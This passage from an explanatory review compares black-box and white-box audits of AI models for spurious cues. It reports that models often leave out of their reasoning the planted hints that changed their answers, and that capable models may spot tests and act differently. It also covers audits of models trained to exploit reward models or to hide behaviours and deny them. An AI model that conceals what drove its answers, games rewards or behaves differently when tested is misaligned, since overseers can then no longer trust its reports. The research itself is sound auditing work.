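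Young did this with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. An answer counted as influenced if it changed to the hinted one. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint.

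The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% for hints from the stolen answer key, 53.9% for hints from the professor and 35.5% for hints from the earlier conversation.

The number of parameters active for each token explained only 7% of the variation in how often models acknowledged the hints. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they acknowledged the hints 56.3% and 81.0% of the time, respectively. More capable models acknowledged the hints more often in this experiment. The six models that were most accurate without hints had an average rate of 77.7%, compared with 59.6% for the other six.

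The rates are uncertain. A second method of judging the reasoning gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's opinion. Some answers may also have changed by chance. One hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers changed to match it. If the same number of the 650 changes after the "earlier conversation" hint were accidental, the models would have acknowledged about half of the rest.

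Earlier models generally mentioned cues less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven cues. When the cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it between 0% and 59.4% of the time, depending on the cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, mentioned it at most 6.7% of the time for any cue.

A tester who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning. Young searched for telltale words such as "professor" and found them in the reasoning of about 87.5% of influenced answers but in only 28.6% of the answers themselves. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 influenced answers, where the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. Searching for words overstates how often models acknowledge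 a hint, because the reasoning may repeat the hint without admitting its influence.

Planted hints are also more obvious than most spurious cues. Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 decide on pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed within a pair, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one such pair, it rejected the first version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the second, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

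Someone who read only one of those explanations would have had little reason to suspect that religion affected the decision. Comparing the decisions reveals the effect whether or not the model mentions the cue. Incomplete reasoning therefore makes it harder to decide which cues to test, but it doesn't affect the test of a cue that someone has already thought of.

Capable models may also detect that an input is a test, for example because a loan application looks artificial, and respond differently than they would to genuine input. Even a well-designed experiment would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use.

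## What access to the model's internals adds

Most of the difficulties so far come from having to learn about a model through its outputs, which Casper and colleagues conclude isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A model has so many possible inputs that no finite set of queries can guarantee anything about the rest without further assumptions. Queries can therefore reveal a fault by producing an example of it, but they can't rule one out. A tester who understood the model's computation could predict its response to a whole class of inputs, including untried ones.

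A tester with access to gradients can calculate which small change to an input moves the output most, whereas a black-box tester has to estimate this from many queries. A tester with the weights can alter activations directly, without finding an input that alters them. Developers can also repair a fault more precisely if they know which component causes it.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose no classifier trained on the model's activations can tell whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. They consider this stronger evidence that the model won't pander to the user's politics than any set of test conversations. The logic is sound, because a model can't respond to a distinction that its activations don't contain. But a classifier can also fail because it is too simple, and a language model that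 has just read "I'm a conservative" will nearly always hold that information somewhere. The test will therefore usually show that the model represents the user's stated politics, but not whether the model uses that information.

Even with access to a model's internals, a tester has to measure its reliance on a spurious correlation the way a black-box tester does, by changing something and observing the output.

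### Editing a concept instead of a text

Cyberey and colleagues do this with a steering vector, a direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept such as gender. The edit doesn't depend on finding every word that hints at gender, which is where deleting "she" and "her" from a loan application fails. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts that express the concept to different degrees. For gender, these were sentences by ChatGPT that reflect common stereotypes. For race, they were texts in African American Language and in mainstream English.
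2. Run the model on each text. Record its activations and how much more probable it finds one end of the concept than the other, such as female over male. Subtract the average activation for neutral texts, then average the activations with these differences in probability as weights. The result is the steering vector. A second set of texts determines which layer of the model to use and how long the vector should be.
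3. Give the model a decision to make, with any explicit mention of the concept removed or set to "unknown".
4. At the chosen layer, remove the activation's existing component along the vector, then add λ times the vector. Do this at every token.
5. Repeat with λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 5), the neutral average is (1, 4), and the gender direction runs along the first number. The activation's component along that direction is 3 − 1 = 2, and removing it gives (1, 5). Adding λ times a steering vector of (2, 0) then gives (2, 5) for λ = 0.5 and (−1, 5) for λ = −1. The second number, which might encode the applicant's credit history, stays at 5 throughout.

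The researchers applied this to four simulated decisions: convicting a defendant (or choosing between a life and a death sentence), rating a loan applicant, admitting a student to a university, and answering medical exam questions. They used three general language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and models of similar size adapted to law, finance and medicine. For comparison, they ran black-box tests that edited the prompt.

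On the admissions and medical tasks, both approaches mostly found differences of less than one percentage point. Their results differed more on credit. The table shows the results for a "bad credit" rating in percentage points, where a negative number means that the model was less likely to give this rating to women than to men. The two steering vectors come from different collections of texts.

| Model | Gender field | First names | Steering, vector 1 | Steering, vector 2 |
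|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

For a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, every method gave a figure between −0.9 and −1.8, although two of the paper's tables differ on which figure belongs to which method.

The first names served as a validity check. If the steering vector had picked up an effect that exists only inside the model, inserting strongly male or female names should not have reproduced it. For Llama-3.1-8B and the finance model, inserting names moved the result away from the one the gender field gave and towards the one steering gave. A name's position along the vector also correlated, at 0.70 to 0.82, with the share of girls among American babies given that name.

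The researchers also checked whether steering affected anything besides gender. They estimated how much of the variation in the ratings was explained by each of the five most influential other variables, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07.

### Effects that ordinary inputs may never produce

The results from names and from steering agree only for the names most strongly tied to one sex. Adding names with about a tenth of their bearers from the other sex shrank Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 4.26 points to 1.26.

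The figures also measure different things. The gap for names is the full difference between a female and a male applicant, while the steering figure is the change per unit of λ. The masculine and feminine ends of the scale are two units apart, so a slope of −5.11 implies a difference of about 10 points, more than twice the gap for names.

In the trials, all four models convicted black defendants less often than white ones, by 6.35 to 14.70 points, when the prompt stated the defendant's race. When only the dialect differed, three of the four convicted speakers of African American Language slightly less often. But when the researchers steered the activations towards "black", all four convicted more often. So for three of the models, neither kind of edit to the text shifted convictions in the same direction as steering. The researchers did not test names on this task.

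The results don't show whether steering exposed a bias that some other text would trigger or pushed the models into states that no defendant's statement would cause. In the trials, vectors from two different sources always produced effects in the same direction, which Cyberey and colleagues count in the method's favour. This makes it less likely that one odd collection of texts explains the result, but both vectors could still push the models into states that ordinary text doesn't produce. The size of the effect was less consistent. For Saul-7B, the legal model, it was 19.66 points with one vector and 4.62 with the other, which came from a different layer.

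Part of the concern is that the method adds the same amount of the concept at every token, including commas and words like "the". In ordinary text, some words carry much more information about gender or race than others. A steered activation can therefore be as unusual for the later layers as a photograph covered in black squares is for an image network. A tester could check this by comparing steered activations with those from many real inputs, or by finding a text that produces a similar shift and seeing whether the decision changes in the same way.

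Steering can also give a smaller figure than a black-box test. On the admissions task, stating the applicant's race in addition to a name made Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate 3.18 points higher for black applicants than for white ones. The two steering vectors gave differences of 0.88 and 0.14 points. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That guarantee covers only the inputs tested, but results from a steered model lack even that, because the steered model is not the system people use.

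### Searching a network's components by text

A steering vector needs a concept that someone has already named. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, try to find out which concepts a network's components respond to without starting from one suspected cue. SemanticLens works on an image network as follows:

1. For each component, usually a single neuron, find the images that excite it most and crop them to the parts responsible. Thirty images per neuron were enough for ImageNet.
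2. Run the crops through a model such as CLIP, which places images and texts in a shared space, and average the results. Each neuron now has a position in that space.
3. Type in a word such as "watermark". The neurons closest to the word's position are the likely detectors of watermarks.
4. Trace the network's output for a class back through its layers to estimate how much each neuron contributed.

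In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over photographs. A search for "person" found a neuron that responds to dark skin and contributed to recognising steel drums.

The researchers also examined how the network recognises an ox. Some of the important neurons matched none of the labels on their list. They looked at the images that activated these neurons and found that one responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks, all of which often appear with oxen in the training photographs. This comes closer to finding an unnamed cue than most of the methods described earlier, because the tester only has to look through the important neurons that have no label.

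The researchers tested how these cues affected the output by generating pictures that contained them but no ox. When a picture contained only one of the cues (a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person), the network's score for "ox" was almost always lower than for real photographs of oxen (AUC above 0.98). When pictures contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. The cues therefore worked mainly in combination, and a tester who had read only the neurons' contributions could easily have overestimated the effect of a palm tree alone.

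The same caution applies to the researchers' broadest finding, which is that neurons for spurious or background features contributed to recognising each of 26 other ImageNet classes. Snow contributed to recognising shovels, for example, and a child to recognising screwdrivers. The finding is good evidence that such features are common inside the network, but not that they often change its answers.

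Dreyer and colleagues also used SemanticLens to find and correct faults in a network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. They could compare its neurons with the ABCDE rule, a checklist of a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. A neuron that responds to irregular borders fits the rule, unlike one that responds to a ruler at the edge of the photograph. This checklist is a better standard than a list made up for oxen. However, the network was a VGG-16, and in an ImageNet version of that design the researchers found several neurons that each respond to more than one concept. A single label can't describe such a neuron, so its match with a medical checklist is hard to interpret.

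### Reading cues from a classifier's weights

In image search, a person types the words. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, let the training data supply them. Their method, BEE, applies to a common way of adapting a foundation model, in which developers keep its embeddings and train a simple classifier on top:

1. Write captions for the training images with a captioning model, and extract phrases from the captions. For text data, extract phrases directly.
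2. Have a language model and a dictionary remove phrases that describe any of the classes. "Ladder truck" would go, but "firemen" would stay.
3. Give each class a starting set of weights equal to the embedding of its name, and train the classifier. During training, the weights for "fire truck" move away from the embedding of those words and towards whatever else helps to pick out fire trucks.
4. Score each remaining phrase by its similarity to the class's trained weights, minus its lowest similarity to any class. Keep the phrases above a cut-off, which the method sets where the ranked scores level off.

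If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.4 to the weights for "fire truck" and its lowest similarity to any class is −0.1, it scores 0.5. A phrase that is equally similar to every class scores zero, however high the similarity.

BEE doesn't need any images in which the cue or the class appears without the other. Error-based methods do, because they look for cues in the model's mistakes on held-out data. If every fire truck in the data appears with firemen, the model may make no mistakes to examine.

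For ImageNet, the researchers tested three of the cues by generating 1,000 pictures with each cue and 1,000 without it:

| Animal and added cue | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Wrong class suggested by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog, man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog, shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

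Without the cue, the classifier never gave any of these wrong answers. The paper's headline claim that cues cut ImageNet accuracy "by up to 95%" refers to peafowl in these generated pictures, not to ImageNet as a whole.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from adding a second subject, which makes the animal less prominent. This is a weaker explanation for the rise in "fire truck" from 0% to 93.4%. Pictures of peafowl beside dentists or gardeners would have helped to test it, just as random patches helped DeGrave and colleagues interpret their swaps of X-ray markers. Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the peafowl pictures with firemen, but by varying amounts. AlexNet's accuracy fell to 4.6%, while Swin-B, a transformer, fell only to 81.5%.

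BEE also found a cue in radiologists' notes. In the MIMIC-CXR collection, notes about healthy patients often say that a chest examination showed nothing, while notes about sick patients name the disease. The classifier's weights for "no finding" had moved towards phrases such as "chest examination". When the researchers added this phrase to every note, the classifier recognised 2.1% more of the healthy cases and 2.2% fewer of the others. It also labelled a test sentence "no finding" when the sentence mentioned a chest examination but explicitly reported disease. The average effect is small, but labelling sick patients as healthy is a dangerous error.

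In both cases, the classifier's weights suggested the cue, and queries on edited inputs then measured its effect. BEE needed only the foundation model's embeddings and the training data, which some developers of commercial models might provide more readily than the model's weights.

### Switching off spurious features

If a spurious concept has its own component in a model, a developer may be able to switch it off. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. In a common version, its training minimises

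‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ fᵢ,

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and fᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of direction i. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises using many directions at once, which encourages each direction to stand for something specific.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to repair a classifier that distinguishes nurses from professors using their online biographies. They trained the classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, using only female nurses and male professors, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. They then found the autoencoder features that most influenced the classifier, judged by eye which ones concerned gender rather than profession, and switched those off.

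Switching off the gender features raised the classifier's accuracy from about 62% to 88% on biographies in which gender and profession were balanced. Further training with those features off raised it to about 93%, roughly matching a classifier trained on balanced data. This worked without any biographies of male nurses or female professors in training, and a developer has no such counterexamples when a spurious correlation is perfect. But the researchers had created the correlation and knew that gender was the cue. If the cue had been a reference number or a turn of phrase, they might have looked at the features for it and judged them harmless.

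### A clinical audit through queries alone

The strongest recent evidence that internals may add little comes from Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using data from a large trial of the 1990s. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network and used 25 facts about each patient. The researchers then made 24 faulty copies, each with one planted flaw:

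- In eight copies, the predicted risk was too low for a subgroup of patients. The reduction was large enough to turn a risk of 50% into 27%.
- In eight, an established risk factor such as age worked in reverse.
- In eight, the risk jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age or blood pressure.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without being told which were faulty. It could write and run code that queried the model, but it had no access to the model's internals. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of faulty copies. All three misses were on the same copy, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Astra listed the flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits.

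The rest of the list was less reliable. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Three-quarters of the failed reports described something real that was small or affected only some patients. The other quarter, 15% of all checkable reports, described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, so a report from Astra that a model has a fault is weak evidence on its own. A script that the researchers wrote to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. Astra's prompt named the same three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind it wasn't told about.

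Liu and Yang also asked Astra to list surprising relationships in the clean models, then tested these on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Some of those that did not hold may be real but too weak to detect. Still, Astra's formulas reproduced the models' outputs very accurately, but this did not help it tell which relationships were spurious. Astra would have needed patient data for that even if it had seen the models' weights.

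In audits of two of the clean neural networks, Astra's formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in outputs when the weights were visible, compared with 94.7% through queries alone. This comparison covers only how well the formulas describe clean networks, so it doesn't show whether seeing the weights helps to find a flaw.

The same researchers did test that in an earlier experiment, reported in *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026). They trained networks with up to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. One network learned from records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra identified this subgroup in all three audits with access to the weights and all three without it. On an otherwise similar network trained on correct records, Astra raised only one false alarm, in an audit with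 access to the weights.

Being able to run code mattered much more for Astra than seeing the weights. With the weights but no tools, it recovered a planted interaction in a network of 3,457 weights in only one of three attempts under the standard instruction. With code, it succeeded every time, whether or not it could see the weights.

Repairing the model required its weights, but the repairs went less well. Astra was asked to correct the subgroup's understated risk without changing other patients' risk. It used code to raise the subgroup's log-odds by 1.48 to 1.49, close to the target of 1.6, but this also shifted other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average. A simple script came slightly closer to the target and shifted other patients' log-odds slightly less.

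These results contradict the idea that a rigorous audit always needs the weights, at least for small models with a few named inputs, but the test conditions suited black-box probing unusually well. The clinical models take about two dozen numbers and return an exact score, and one script can query them thousands of times for free. With so few inputs, queries can map much of the function, so seeing the weights adds little. An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 200,000 times as many weights as the largest of the simulated networks, takes thousands of words as input and may return only text. Liu and Yang cite an experiment on small radiotherapy-planning networks in which reading the weights did better than black-box access with no tools and a limited number of requests. They conclude that the budget for computation and queries matters more than whether the weights are visible.

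### Comparisons on language models

Two experiments with planted behaviours in language models allow a closer comparison, and their results support different conclusions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This favours greater access, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, which can be searched for odd patterns without any white-box method. Casper and colleagues call access to information such as training data outside-the-box access, and recommend it alongside access to the weights.

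*AuditBench* (2026) compares the tools more directly. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator examined them with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not improve the investigator's success, so the result may partly reflect how well current AI agents use such tools rather than how much information the internals contain.

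Neither experiment tests spurious correlations in the strict sense. A hidden loyalty or a habit of flattery affects many conversations, and an investigator can provoke it with a good question, whereas a hospital tag affects only the images that contain it. The benchmark is a good reason not to assume that white-box tools are better, but it provides less evidence about rare cues.

### Missing concepts, doubtful labels and closed weights

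Access to the weights doesn't solve the problem of finding cues that nobody has named. The gradient-based heat maps that missed unknown cues had full access to the network, and newer methods still depend on a list of concepts. A steering vector tests only the concept it was built for. BEE tests phrases from generated captions, and a caption such as "a dog lying on grass" leaves out a slight blur from the camera. SemanticLens leaves unlabelled neurons for a person to inspect, which helps only if they recognise what the images have in common.

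The labels can be wrong too. SemanticLens gives each neuron the label that fits best according to a CLIP-type model, and the tests of 194 such models showed that they rely on backgrounds themselves. If a neuron responds to horns but most of the horned animals in its images stand on grass, SemanticLens may label it "grass". A tester would then report a spurious cue that the network doesn't use. Steering assumes that a concept lies along a single direction, but Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that some features need several. In that case, removing one direction leaves part of the concept in place.

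These problems make it important to test any finding from the internals on ordinary inputs, as the studies of oxen and fire trucks did. A tester can use the same edits and queries as before, but needs far fewer of them because only a few candidates remain.

Outsiders can't access the internals of many commercial models. Testing a similar open model is a poor substitute, since even two sizes of the same model can rely on different cues. Casper and colleagues describe ways for developers to provide access without handing over the weights. An auditor could practise on a mock version of the model, then send code to the developer's servers and receive only the results. For more sensitive work, auditors could visit the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. The auditors' contracts would penalise leaks.

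Remote access needs careful limits because some results reveal more than they appear to. According to Casper and colleagues, sharing a small part of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. A steering test of loan decisions needs much less access. The developer could apply the vector on its own servers and return only the changed probabilities of "good" and "bad" credit, as long as the auditor could choose the texts used to compute the vector and the applications to test.
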